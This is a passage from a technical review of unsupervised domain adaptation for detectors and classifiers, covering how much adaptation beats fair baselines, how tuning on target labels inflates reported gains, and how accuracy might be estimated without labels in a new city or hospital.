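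This plateau contradicts a common reading of adaptation theory, which predicts that target-domain error should keep falling as unlabelled data grow. Kalluri and colleagues propose that feature alignment levelled off because the discriminator learned to tell source from target about as well with a quarter of the images as with all of them, so the rest gave the feature extractor little new to correct. Self-training also levelled off, and it uses no discriminator, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

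In the main experiment, the smaller sets kept the full set's class proportions, which a company without labels could not arrange. But random selection gave a similar result, and half of the images were usually enough.

Englert and colleagues found the same pattern in driving scenes. Adding the extra Cityscapes images, which come from the same distribution as the first set, changed the adapted score from 79.8 to 79.5 with GTA5 as the source and left it at 81.5 with three synthetic datasets as the source. More varied target images had mixed effects. Adding four other real datasets raised the score by 0.5 in one case, lowered it by 0.2 in another and raised it by 1.4 in a third, from 80.8 to 82.2. The company would probably gain more from a few hours of video in different districts, seasons and weather than from a thousand hours on the same routes.

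### From one city or country to another

Synthetic images differ from real ones mainly in appearance, but a new city can also contain different things. *No More Discrimination* (Chen et al., 2017) adapted road-scene segmentation from one city to others. *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang et al., 2020) studied detectors that locate cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Differences in car size explained much of the accuracy these detectors lost when they moved between countries. Making German scans match American ones in weather or image quality would not remove those size differences.

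More recent results for driving are modest. Englert and colleagues found that adapting from BDD100K (American streets) to Cityscapes (mostly German streets) gained 2.6 points, but the gain disappeared when the source data also included Mapillary Vistas and ACDC.

Outside driving, results between places vary more widely. Kay and colleagues built a test from sonar video that fisheries staff use to count salmon. The source and target are two locations on an Alaskan river, with different backgrounds and sonar signals. With COCO pre-training, ALDI++ raised AP50 from 66.7 to 76.1, and MIC did nearly as well. Both beat the detector trained on target labels, which scored 73.8, although Kay and colleagues write in the paper's text that no method beat a fair detector of this kind. With a vision transformer, the gain was only 2.1 points, and training on target labels was clearly better. Two of the older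 methods scored below the source-only baseline in both runs without a transformer.

In one test, Kalluri and colleagues trained models to classify scenes in photographs from the USA, then tested them on photographs from Asia. Without adaptation, accuracy fell from 57.2% in the USA to 36.1% in Asia for ResNet-50, an older network, and from 63.1% to 42.5% for Swin, a newer one. Better networks were more accurate in both places, but the drop was about 21 points for all five networks compared.

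Adaptation made this loss worse. The team tested four adaptation methods, each with three sets of pre-training images, and all twelve adapted models scored lower in Asia than the unadapted model with the same pre-training. With ImageNet pre-training, the unadapted model scored 34.6% and the adapted ones between 26.9% and 33.0%. The same four methods, also with ImageNet, raised accuracy by 9.6 to 12.7 points when the target images were drawings of birds instead of photographs.

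The methods therefore worked when the same things looked different, but not when the places differed. Kalluri and colleagues do not investigate why. Class proportions may differ between the places, which Zhao and colleagues showed defeats feature alignment. A market or restaurant in Asia may also look quite unlike one in the USA, which would often make a model's confident guesses wrong. Classifying scenes is a different task from finding pedestrians, and these methods are older and simpler than VFM-UDA++. But the company also faces a change of geography, and no adapted model in that comparison beat its baseline.

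### What fair baselines leave of the case for adaptation

The strongest argument for adaptation is that it made scores less sensitive to the choice of source data in experiments by Englert and colleagues. When they replaced one of their three synthetic datasets, UrbanSyn, with SynScapes, the source-only score fell from 79.7 to 75.9, but the adapted score fell only from 81.5 to 80.8. Across all five source collections they compared, source-only scores varied by 11.2 points and adapted scores by only 2.9. They suggest that the unlabelled target images keep the model from depending too heavily on the source data.

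This matters because the company can't know which collection suits city B. Both mixtures contain three synthetic street datasets, and an engineer would have had little basis for predicting that one was nearly 4 points better for Cityscapes. Adaptation greatly reduces the harm from a bad choice. In these runs it lost 0.3 points at worst and gained 8.0 at best, and the only new data it needed was video the company already has. A company with no labels from city B would be sensible to take that risk, especially if its simulator is limited.

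Adaptation looks like a less safe bet with other methods and targets. All five comparisons used one adaptation method and one target, the dataset researchers have used for years to develop such methods. On Sim10k, five published methods performed worse than a fair baseline when the network had been trained on COCO. Kay and colleagues also point out that they and earlier detection researchers used target labels to choose their models, so even the gains over a fair baseline are upper limits on what a company without labels could expect.

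Compared with fair baselines, adaptation gains several points when the labelled data come from one video game, and little or nothing when those data are varied and the pre-trained network is strong. Carmakers are more likely to be in the second situation, as Englert and colleagues argue. In their comparison, the best model that used no Cityscapes labels scored 83.0. It was trained on three real datasets without adaptation, so it still relied on people having labelled many other streets.

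The company cannot use these gains to predict what its detector would score in city B. Even if it could count on adaptation to add 2 points, it would not know the score without adaptation, which can vary widely from one dataset to another. Wei and colleagues trained one model on three synthetic datasets and tested it, without adaptation, on three sets of real streets. It scored 79.0 on Cityscapes, 74.7 on Mapillary Vistas and 63.7 on BDD100K. That 15.3-point spread is almost twice the largest gain from adaptation in Englert and colleagues' comparison, though some of the spread may reflect harder images or less consistent labels.

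## How much of the reported gain depends on target labels used for tuning?

A company without labels from city B has to decide how to train its detector, when to stop training and which model to install. Most researchers have made these decisions using the target labels in their benchmarks. They then report the best model they found, which a team without labels may not be able to identify. Kay and colleagues used target labels to choose their detectors, including the one that raised AP50 from 66.7 to 76.1 on sonar video of salmon.

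### Where the labels come in

Every adaptation method has hyperparameters, settings that an engineer fixes before training. In the self-training method described earlier, they include the weights λ₁ and λ₂, the confidence threshold of 0.968 and the smoothing factor α. A researcher can try several values and keep those that give the highest score on the target labels. The researcher can also use these labels to choose between methods and to decide when to stop training. In Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, target accuracy peaked early and then declined, so anyone who could see it would have stopped near the peak. The training program never reads the target labels in these cases, so researchers still call the method unsupervised.

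Wilson and Cook noted in 2018 that some groups tuned their methods on some or all of the target labels, and that one could read such results as an upper bound on how well a method could perform. To check how common the practice was, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reviewed 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which came with official code. In 30 of the 35, the code chose models by their score on all the target labels. Of the other five, two used a subset of the labels, one combined target labels with another criterion, and two used none.

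Only 11 of the 35 papers named a selection procedure, and the code followed it in only two of those. Eight of the 11 named a procedure that needs no target labels, but the code for at least five of those eight used the oracle. Readers therefore can't rely on a paper's description of its selection procedure, though the mismatch doesn't prove that any particular published score came from the oracle, because released code can differ from what a team originally ran.

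The review covered image classification, so it does not establish how researchers tuned the methods for driving scenes. The driving papers do document a slower kind of tuning, in which researchers use test scores to decide which ideas to keep. Scores on the test from GTA5 to Cityscapes come from the same 500 labelled validation images. Hoyer and colleagues, for example, needed target labels to show that sampling rare classes more often improved DAFormer. Later methods reused parts that did well on this test, so even a team that uses a published method unchanged benefits from years of feedback from Cityscapes labels. The scores alone do not show how much of the improvement is specific to the streets in Cityscapes.

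### Choosing a model without labels

A validator is a score computed without target labels and used to choose among trained models. The most common ones are simple:

- **Source accuracy** is the share of held-out source images that the adapted model classifies correctly. Some researchers use the loss on those images instead.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model's predictions on target images are, and lower is taken to be better.
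- **InfoMax** rewards predictions that are individually confident but spread evenly over the classes.
- **Soft neighbourhood density** measures how closely the features of each target image resemble those of other target images, on the theory that a good model forms dense clusters.
- **Cluster agreement** groups the target images by their features and checks how well the groups match the model's predicted classes. V-measure and adjusted mutual information (AMI) are two versions.

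A few methods for tuning without target labels are more elaborate. Reverse validation adapts a model to the target, uses that model's pseudo-labels to adapt a second model back to the source, and scores the second model on the source labels. Importance weighting and Deep Embedded Validation (DEV) score a model on source images, giving more weight to those that resemble the target.

Each score can be high for a bad model. Source accuracy says nothing directly about city B. A model that confidently gives every image the same class has almost no entropy. InfoMax corrects this particular fault by adding a term:

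InfoMax = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy. If a model confidently labels every crop "pedestrian", both terms are 0 and so is the score. If it confidently labels half the crops "pedestrian" and half "background", the first term is 1 bit, the second is 0, and the score is 1, the highest possible with two classes. But suppose only a tenth of city B's crops show a pedestrian. A model that is certain and always right then scores 0.47, while a model that confidently labels half the crops "pedestrian" scores 1, even though it is wrong about at least four in every ten crops. InfoMax therefore favours the wrong model when the classes are uneven in size, as they usually are on a street.

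Soft neighbourhood density has a similar weakness, because a model that maps all the target images to one dense cluster scores very well. Musgrave and colleagues saw this happen when they used each validator to choose among models trained with many methods and settings on 11 pairs of source and target. On all 11, the model with the best density score was no more accurate than random guessing. *Tune it the Right Way*, which introduced the score, had suggested first discarding models that do badly on the source data. Doing so raised the accuracy of the models DEV selected, which had also been at chance level, but made no difference for the density score.

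InfoMax avoided that kind of collapse but still lost a lot of accuracy. On one transfer between two sets of photographs of office objects, its choice scored 77.8%, while the oracle's scored 94.7%. On most of the 11 pairs, the accuracy lost through selection was larger than the difference between the best adaptation method and DANN, an adversarial method from 2016. A researcher comparing two new methods under oracle selection may therefore be measuring a difference that a user wouldn't notice.

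### What remains of the gain

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, measured more systematically how much accuracy is lost when hyperparameters and checkpoints are chosen without target labels. They ran six adaptation methods on 21 pairs of source and target, with ten random sets of hyperparameters for each method and 20 checkpoints from each run, and compared 15 validators. The table gives the average accuracy in the target domain. The label-free column uses AMI, the best validator for the adapted models, to select those models, and source accuracy to select the source-only baseline.

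| Model | Chosen with target labels | Chosen without |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| Adapted (average of six methods) | 69.9 | 66.3 |

A paper that tunes its own method with target labels and its baseline without them would report a gain of 6.4 points, from 63.5 to 69.9. If neither side uses target labels, the gain is 2.8 points, so more than half of the 6.4 points comes from tuning with target labels. Even 2.8 is slightly high, because target labels were needed to find that AMI was the best of the 15. Selecting by source accuracy, the obvious choice for a team that had not seen this comparison, gave the adapted models 65.6, a gain of 2.1 points.

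Methods vary widely around this average. Minimum class confusion (MCC), which trains a model to avoid dividing its probability between classes, reached 72.4 with target labels and 69.7 when V-measure was used to choose the model. Its gain of about 6 points over the baseline would be worth having. Without target labels, MCD, which trains two classifiers and works on the images where they disagree, never beat the baseline by more than a point, and it fell to 31.2 with one version of cluster agreement. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that engineers consider how easily a method can be tuned as well as its best score.

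Results were worse when the source data were unavailable during adaptation. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in 65 classes, the unadapted, source-only model scored 56.5%. V-measure did well again, and the models it selected averaged 61.3%. But for one of the three methods, four of the validators selected models with an accuracy below 2%, about as good as guessing, even though the source-only model was among the candidates each time.

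Test-time adaptation worked well on the usual benchmark of small images with artificial noise, blur or fog, where TENT raised accuracy from 70.6% to about 84% with most validators. On Office-Home, where the differences between domains are real, no combination of method and validator matched the unadapted model's 57.0%, and several fell below 10%. Ericsson and colleagues call this risk of failure a likely "fatal blocker" for deployment. A company that wanted a car's detector to adapt on the road would need some other way to rule out such failures, because these validators could not.

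Similar problems appear outside image recognition. Lalou and colleagues tuned 20 older adaptation methods without target labels on 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. Some methods lost up to 10% accuracy compared with tuning on target labels. Among the validators, entropy, DEV and soft neighbourhood density had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.06 or less), while importance weighting reached 0.56 and their version of reverse validation 0.71. Even with those two, a model scoring close to 1 could have an accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%. The scores might be good enough for choosing between two models, but they give little assurance that the chosen model is accurate.

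CORAL and linear optimal transport did best on average and were among the simplest methods. Each applies one linear transformation to make the source features resemble the target features. On the eight real datasets, neither scored below the source-only baseline, and linear optimal transport gained between 0 and 23 points. Lalou and colleagues suggest that some other methods lost more because they have more settings to choose.

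### Adaptation and selection in medical imaging

The most thorough test so far is Xiong and colleagues' study of medical images, published in August 2026. Earlier benchmarks mostly used validators to choose among checkpoints of one method. A hospital also has to choose the method, so Xiong and colleagues tested both choices together.

They built eleven transfers from nine datasets. Five involved diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans collected by different studies. Four involved pneumonia in chest X-rays, for example transferring from adults to children, and two involved glaucoma in two kinds of eye image. The team trained ten adaptation methods, two of them designed for medical images, and scored the results with 13 validators. They repeated each configuration on different splits or with different random seeds, training over 80,000 models in total. They report balanced accuracy,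 which is the average of the share of sick people and the share of healthy people that a model classifies correctly. A model that gives everyone the same diagnosis therefore scores 50%, however common the disease is.

Choosing among all the methods and checkpoints with target labels gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target data. The chosen models beat the source-only model in every transfer. When a validator chose without target labels, the average fell to 78.2%. This loss, the selection gap, averaged 6.4 points and was largest, at 10.6 points, in the transfer from adult to child X-rays. Xiong and colleagues repeated that transfer with three other networks, and the gap was still 6.1 to 8.3 points.

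These figures overstate how well the validators would work in practice, because the 78.2% uses whichever of the 13 did best on each transfer, and a hospital could not know which one that was. The table uses the published results for each transfer to work out how a hospital would do if it chose one validator in advance. It gives averages over all eleven transfers for three validators, including DEV-N (a variant of DEV), which was chosen because it did best across all the methods. CDAN is an adversarial alignment method.

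| How the model is chosen | Source-only | CDAN | MCC | All methods pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 79.9 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| DEV-N | 73.4 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Source loss | 73.8 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| InfoMax | 74.2 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

With any single validator, the gap to the oracle is at least 10.3 points. Choosing from all the methods with target labels gives a gain of 4.6 points over the source-only model. Choosing with DEV-N gives a gain of 0.8, and the other two validators select adapted models that are worse on average than the source-only ones. Entropy, which is not in the table, was far worse. In four of the eleven transfers it selected a model with a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, the score for giving every patient the same diagnosis.

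Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how well each validator ranks models, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when the validator puts the models in the right order, 0 when its order is unrelated to accuracy and −1 when its order is reversed. For one transfer between brain-scan datasets, the source loss ranked the checkpoints of a single method fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57, but across all the methods the correlation was −0.04.

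That drop exaggerates the difference. For the second figure, the team kept only the ten checkpoints of each method that the validator scored highest. This removes the bad models, which are the easiest to rank, and would lower the correlation even if there were only one method. The drop is also a single example. But most of the other validators also had weak or negative correlations across methods, and reliability varied even when a validator ranked checkpoints from only one method. On one pair of eye-image types, a validator ranked one method's checkpoints well (a correlation of 0.88) but tended to rank another's backwards (−0.42).

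Comparisons across methods probably fail partly because several validators are also used as training losses. InfoMax began as an adaptation method, and MCC's training loss is one of the 13 validators. A method that trains a model to make confident, evenly spread predictions will produce high InfoMax scores whether or not the predictions are right. Xiong and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it would account for one of the worst results. In a transfer between eye images, selecting an MCC checkpoint by InfoMax gave a balanced accuracy of 42.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

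Combining many models did better than relying on one validator. The team took the checkpoint that each validator selected for each method and averaged all their predictions, which needs no target labels. This scored 78.0% on average, almost as good as knowing the best validator in advance and about 4 points above a source-only model chosen by source loss. The comparison with the source-only model is not quite fair, because averaging several source-only models would probably help too. Averaging also takes a lot of computation, since 13 validators and nine methods can require over a hundred predictions for each image. It can also fail badly. On one transfer between X-ray datasets, it scored 55.1%, against 68.6% for the source-only model chosen by source loss.

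### Could the selection gap be luck?

Some of the gap may not be a real loss. The oracle picks the checkpoint with the highest score from more than a thousand, and the paper reports that score as the chosen model's accuracy. Part of that score is luck, especially when the test set is small.

For the brain scans, each test set contained only about 100 people. A model that is right about 85% of people in general would often score between 81% and 89% on a sample of that size, since the standard error is 3.6 points. Suppose ten such models are equally good and make independent mistakes. The best score among them would average about 90.5%. Selecting the model with that score, as an oracle does, would appear to gain 5.5 points over a random choice, even though the models are equally good. Balanced accuracy can be even noisier. One of the brain-scan datasets has 85 people with Alzheimer's disease,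 or about 17 in each test set, so changing the model's diagnosis for one of them can move the score by nearly 3 points.

Repeating the experiment on five splits of the data doesn't remove this effect, because the oracle selection seems to have been repeated on each split. In one brain-scan transfer, the models selected from all the methods averaged 93.2%, while the best single method, with its checkpoints chosen the same way, averaged 92.1%. That is possible only if different methods scored highest on different splits.

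The real checkpoints are far from independent. Many come from the same training run, a few hundred steps apart, and make nearly the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may give no more chance of a luckily high score than a few dozen separate models would. The published averages are not enough to work out the exact effect.

The chest and eye datasets are larger, with between about 6,000 and 27,000 images, so luck should affect their results much less. If luck explained most of the gap, the gap should nearly vanish there. It averaged 5.6 points over those six transfers, compared with 7.3 over the five brain-scan transfers, and the largest gap was in chest X-rays. So luck probably inflates the brain-scan results, but most of the gap looks real. A better experiment would choose the model on half of the target labels and score it on the other half.

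Luck makes the oracle look too good, which widens the gap between it and selection without labels. Using the best validator for each transfer narrows the gap by making selection without labels look too good as well. Removing the second bias alone raises the average gap from 6.4 to at least 10.3 points, which is probably a larger change than correcting for luck would make.

These numbers can't predict the loss for a pedestrian detector, because the study covered only diagnoses with two possible answers and its methods are older than the self-training used for driving scenes. Xiong and colleagues expect selection to be no easier for detection or segmentation, where a model must get many objects or pixels right in each image, but they did not test this. They also tried only three strengths of adaptation for each method. A wider search would probably have produced better models for the oracle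 to select and more bad ones that the validators could select by mistake.

### Do proven settings carry over to a new city?

The company could object that it does not need to tune anything on city B. Researchers have already found settings that work on Cityscapes, and the company can reuse their method, settings and number of training steps. Any target labels used to develop the method would have come from another city, and somebody has already paid for them. If good settings carry over, the selection gap matters only to people who tune from scratch.

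The models that Englert and colleagues adapted to Cityscapes also improved on WildDash2, so the method's benefits extended beyond the streets on which researchers had developed it. The results for CORAL and linear optimal transport suggest that a method with few settings can be a safe default. In the medical results, a hospital that had settled on CDAN and InfoMax in advance would have averaged 76.5%, 5 points more than one that used InfoMax to choose from all the methods.

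But it would have needed a reason to choose CDAN, and published comparisons favoured MCC. On Office-Home, a set of photographs of household objects, Musgrave and colleagues found that MCC averaged 69.8% and CDAN 66.0% when target labels were used for tuning, against 62.6% for the source-only model. Ericsson and colleagues also found MCC the best of the six methods they tested and one of the easiest to tune. A hospital that chose MCC on this evidence, with InfoMax as the validator, would have averaged 71.2%, 3 points below the unadapted model chosen the same way. With the source loss or DEV-N as the validator, MCC would have gained about a point. MCC's results on household objects were therefore little help in predicting how well it would do on X-rays and brain scans.

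A method that did well on one ordinary image benchmark could also do badly on another. Of the methods Musgrave and colleagues tested, STAR was among the best at adapting from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, raising accuracy from 57.7% to 95.0%. On Office-Home it was the worst, at 56.2%, which was 6 points lower than with no adaptation. These scores used the best settings for each pair of domains, so poor tuning does not explain the difference.

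Carrying over exact settings is harder still. Kay and colleagues used fixed settings for the five older methods that made a COCO-trained detector worse on Sim10k. Small differences in settings can also matter a great deal. For every method in Ericsson and colleagues' experiments with random settings, fewer than half of the checkpoints beat the baseline, and for MCD only 15% did. Sensible defaults should do better than random settings, but the result shows that much of the range does harm.

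The company can test the idea first by treating city A, for which it has labels, as the new city. It would train on the simulator, adapt to unlabelled video from city A, and use the city A labels only to choose the settings, which it would then apply unchanged to city B. Ericsson and colleagues consider this kind of test fair, but point out that the best settings for one domain may not be the best for another. A test between two real cities would be closer to the actual problem, because the number of pedestrians and the places where they walk can differ too. The company could run several such tests with public datasets such as BDD100K and Cityscapes. If the same settings beat the source-only baseline in all of them, it would have much better reason to trust those settings in city B than it would from a single good score on Cityscapes.

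## Can accuracy in the target domain be estimated without labels?

Testing its settings on other cities can give the company reason to trust them in city B, but it does not show how often the chosen detector will be wrong there. A safety claim requires that error rate. A label-free accuracy estimate predicts one model's accuracy in the target domain without using target labels. This is harder than what a validator does, which is only to rank models correctly.

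Ranking models without target labels has worked well in some recent tests. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six foundation models for chest X-rays in three transfers between hospitals. The best ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the true order, meaning that only one pair of neighbouring models was swapped. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, scored pre-trained networks before any adaptation by how much closer each target image lies to the nearest source class than to the second nearest. The score correlated strongly with accuracy after adaptation. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, reported a correlation of 0.97 between their own score and target accuracy.

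A hospital could reasonably use such a score to choose a model. But the ranking would look the same whether the best model misdiagnosed 2% of patients or 20%. To turn the score into an error rate, someone has to know the true accuracy of at least a few models on the target data.

### Same images, different labels

The same detector could have different error rates in two versions of city B whose cameras record identical images. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 crops, a blurred figure stands behind glass. These figures are shop mannequins in the first version and people in bus shelters in the second. The detector marks all 50 as background and makes 20 mistakes on the other 950 crops, so its error rate is 2% in the first version and 7% in the second. An estimator that uses only the images and the detector's outputs has the same inputs in both versions, so it must produce the same estimate.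 An estimate of 2% would be 5 points too low in the second version, and an estimate of 4.5% would be off by 2.5 points in both. More video would not help, because the extra images would be identical too.

In general, if the correct labels differ between the two cities on a share m of the images, the true error rates can differ by as much as m. If they differ by m, any single estimate of the error rate is off by at least m/2 in one of the cities. Mehra and colleagues constructed the extreme case, a pair of target domains with opposite labels, where m equals 1.

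They also proved that an adapted model's target error differs from the labelling mismatch by at most the source error plus the distance between the two sets of features. The labelling mismatch is how far the correct labels for the same features differ between source and target. If adaptation brings the source error down to 0.01 and the distance to 0.02, the target error is within 3 percentage points of the mismatch. So as alignment improves, the target error depends more completely on the mismatch, which unlabelled data do not reveal.

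*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) showed that, unless the model is restricted, its accuracy in the target domain can be worked out only if the assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each target image. An engineer would need the same information to build the best possible classifier for the target.

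Two standard assumptions in this field can give different error rates for the same data, so the problem can arise without strange coincidences such as the mannequins. Under covariate shift, a pedestrian is equally likely to appear in a given kind of image in city B and in the source. Under label shift, pedestrians and background each look the same in both places, but pedestrians are more common in one than in the other.

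Suppose a simple detector marks every upright shape as a pedestrian. Of 1,000 source crops, 500 contain an upright shape, and 450 of those are pedestrians. The other 500 crops contain 150 pedestrians who are sitting or half hidden. The detector makes 50 false alarms and misses 150 pedestrians, so its error rate is 20%. In city B, only 250 of 1,000 crops contain an upright shape.

- Under covariate shift, a tenth of those 250 are false alarms, and three tenths of the other 750 crops are missed pedestrians. The error rate is 25%.
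- Under label shift, three quarters of pedestrians and an eighth of background crops are upright, as in the source. City B must then have 200 pedestrians per 1,000 crops. The detector misses 50 of them and raises 100 false alarms, so the error rate is 15%.

The two calculations use the same source data and the same city B images, but one indicates that the detector got worse and the other that it got better.

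### Reweighting the source data

Importance weighting, already familiar as a validator, relies on covariate shift. Its estimate is a weighted average of the model's mistakes on labelled source images:

estimated target error = average over source images of w(x) × error(x), with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of images like x in the source and the target, and error(x) is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In this invented example, the images fall into three groups.

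| Condition | Share of source | Share of city B | Weight | Error rate in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 2% |
| Dusk | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 6% |
| Night | 5% | 30% | 6 | 20% |

The unweighted source error is 3.5%. The weighted estimate is 8.2%, because each night image now counts six times. Weighting also makes the estimate less stable. If the company has 1,000 labelled source images, only 50 of them show the night, and the estimate depends largely on those 50, so its standard error rises from about 0.6 points to 1.8.

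Suppose that a tenth of city B's images show snow and the source has none. The weight for snow would be 10% divided by zero, and there are no source images to apply it to. The other nine tenths of the images contribute 7.4 percentage points to the error rate. Snow could add anywhere from 0 to 10 points, so the true error rate lies between 7.4% and 17.4%, and the labelled data cannot narrow that range.

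Real images do not fall into clear groups, so engineers have to estimate the weights. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DEV, which trains a small classifier to tell source features from target features. If there are equal numbers of images from each domain, a source image that the classifier gives an 80% chance of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. True weights average 1, so DEV also uses any deviation from 1 in the average weight to correct its accuracy estimate and reduce the variance.

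DEV uses the adapted model's features because adaptation usually brings the domains closer, which makes gaps like the missing snow less likely. In a transfer from synthetic to real pictures, You and colleagues used DEV to choose a model whose accuracy was within 0.2 points of the best available. When they used ordinary importance weighting on unadapted features, they got a model that was nearly 18 points worse. These image tests show that DEV worked well for choosing a model, but they don't show that its estimates matched the true error.

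Later results were worse even for choosing between models. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics for Practical and Automatic Domain Adaptation*, found that on Office-Home the model selected using DEV was 4.1 points below the best model on average and 16.9 points below in the worst transfer. They note that DEV can fail if the domains do not overlap or if the source error reaches zero. In the second case, every weight multiplies an error of zero, so the estimated target error is also zero.

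### Thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs no weights. The engineer finds a threshold t on labelled source images, such that the share of predictions with confidence below t equals the share that are wrong. The estimate for the target uses the same threshold:

estimated target error = share of target images with confidence below t

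Suppose the detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 held-out source crops, and exactly 50 of its predictions have confidence below 0.72. ATC then sets the threshold t to 0.72. If the detector's confidence is below t on 120 of 1,000 crops from city B, ATC estimates an error rate of 12%. This assumes that the number of predictions below t still matches the number of errors in city B, though the low-confidence predictions need not be the wrong ones.

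In the original tests, which used entropy in place of confidence, the estimate was often close to the true accuracy. It differed by an average of 0.8 points on new photographs of the ImageNet classes and 2.7 points on satellite images. The average difference was much larger, between 6.6 and 18.3 points, on four datasets where familiar classes contained kinds of object that the training data lacked. A simple form of importance weighting was off by 22 to 32 points on the same data. A new city could easily cause this problem, for example if many people there carry loads or wear clothing that the training images lack.

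The company could try to correct an estimator using labels from other places. Garg and colleagues tried this with a rival method, which compares average confidence in the source and the target. They fitted a correction on labelled shifts with familiar kinds of object and applied it to shifts with unfamiliar ones. In one test, the correction reduced the average difference from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected ATC still did better, at 10.2.

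### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared many models at once. The share of images on which two models give the same answer is easy to compute without labels. For many pairs of neural networks, Baek and colleagues plotted this agreement in the source against agreement in the target. They first applied the function Φ⁻¹, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28). On many benchmarks the points lay close to a straight line, and the accuracies of the individual models lay close to nearly the same line:

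Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The company can therefore fit a and b to the agreement between its models, then insert a model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy. For satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, so a model with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of 86.5%. The line through the true accuracies, which requires target labels, gives 85.5%.

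If agreement does not follow a line, which can be checked without labels, the method may be unreliable. In the main tests, whenever agreement did not follow a line, accuracy did not either. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect line, and the average error of two estimators in percentage points. ALine-D, a refined version of the method, also uses each model's agreement with the others in the target domain.

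| Target data | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photos of CIFAR-10 classes | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| New photos of ImageNet classes | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The warning sign appeared on the last two datasets, where the estimates were poor. These datasets involve new hospitals and new camera sites, which are closer to the company's move than new photographs of familiar objects are. So the company could well see the warning sign too, which would correctly indicate that the method does not apply.

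The company would not have to train many separate models, because checkpoints from a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on the first two datasets. But Baek and colleagues cannot explain why the two lines coincide, and among the kinds of model they tried, this happened only for neural networks. If every network in the set mistakes the people in the bus shelters for background, the networks will agree even though they are all wrong.

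### An upper limit from disagreement

These estimators aim to be right on average. For a safety claim, a limit that the true error rarely exceeds would be more useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derived one by training a second classifier, the critic. The critic learns to agree with the model on source images and to disagree with it as often as possible on target images. If D is the share of images on which the two disagree, then

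target error ≤ source error + (D_target − D_source) + √((n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

The last term allows for chance in sampling. In it, n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target images, and δ is the accepted probability that an unlucky sample makes the limit too low. Suppose the detector's source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source crops and 12% of city B crops. The first two terms add up to 15%. With 5,000 crops from each domain and δ at 1%, the last term adds 4.8 points, so the limit is about 20%. With 50,000 crops from each, it would be 16.5%.

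The limit holds if the true labels disagree with the model's predictions no more than the critic does. The critic is a simple (linear) function of the model's features or outputs, so the true labels could disagree more. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is unlikely, because nobody chose the true labels to defeat the model. If every simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, a low error is more plausible than true labels that follow a very complicated rule. If the detector's features distinguish the 50 crops of figures behind glass from the source images, a critic could label those crops as pedestrians, and the limit would then cover the worse version of the city.

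### Estimates for adapted models

Most tests of these estimators used models trained only on source data. Adaptation trains a model to be more confident on target images, or to make their features harder to tell from source features, and the estimators depend on these properties. For example, the teacher mistook the cyclist for a pedestrian, and confidence in that prediction rose from 0.55 to 0.97 during self-training. With a threshold of 0.72, ATC would count the prediction as an error before adaptation and as correct afterwards, although it was wrong both times.

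Rosenfeld and Garg provide direct evidence for one family of methods. They compared error estimates on 11 image datasets for two groups of models. The first used adversarial feature alignment (DANN and CDAN). The second included source-only models and models adapted by FixMatch, a self-training method, or by BN-adapt. An estimate "covers" the true error if the true error is no higher than the estimate.

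| Method | Covered, no adversarial training | Covered, adversarial training | Average gap, no adversarial training | Average gap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 2% | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| ATC | 30% | 18% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Limit computed from outputs | 99% | 75% | 15.0 | 9.4 |
| Limit computed from features | 100% | 100% | 28.1 | 19.2 |

Without adversarial training, ATC's estimate of the error was at least as high as the true error in only 30% of cases. An estimator that was too high as often as too low would do this about half the time, so ATC was usually too optimistic, and it became more so with adversarial training. The limit computed from outputs almost never failed without adversarial training, but failed in a quarter of cases with it.

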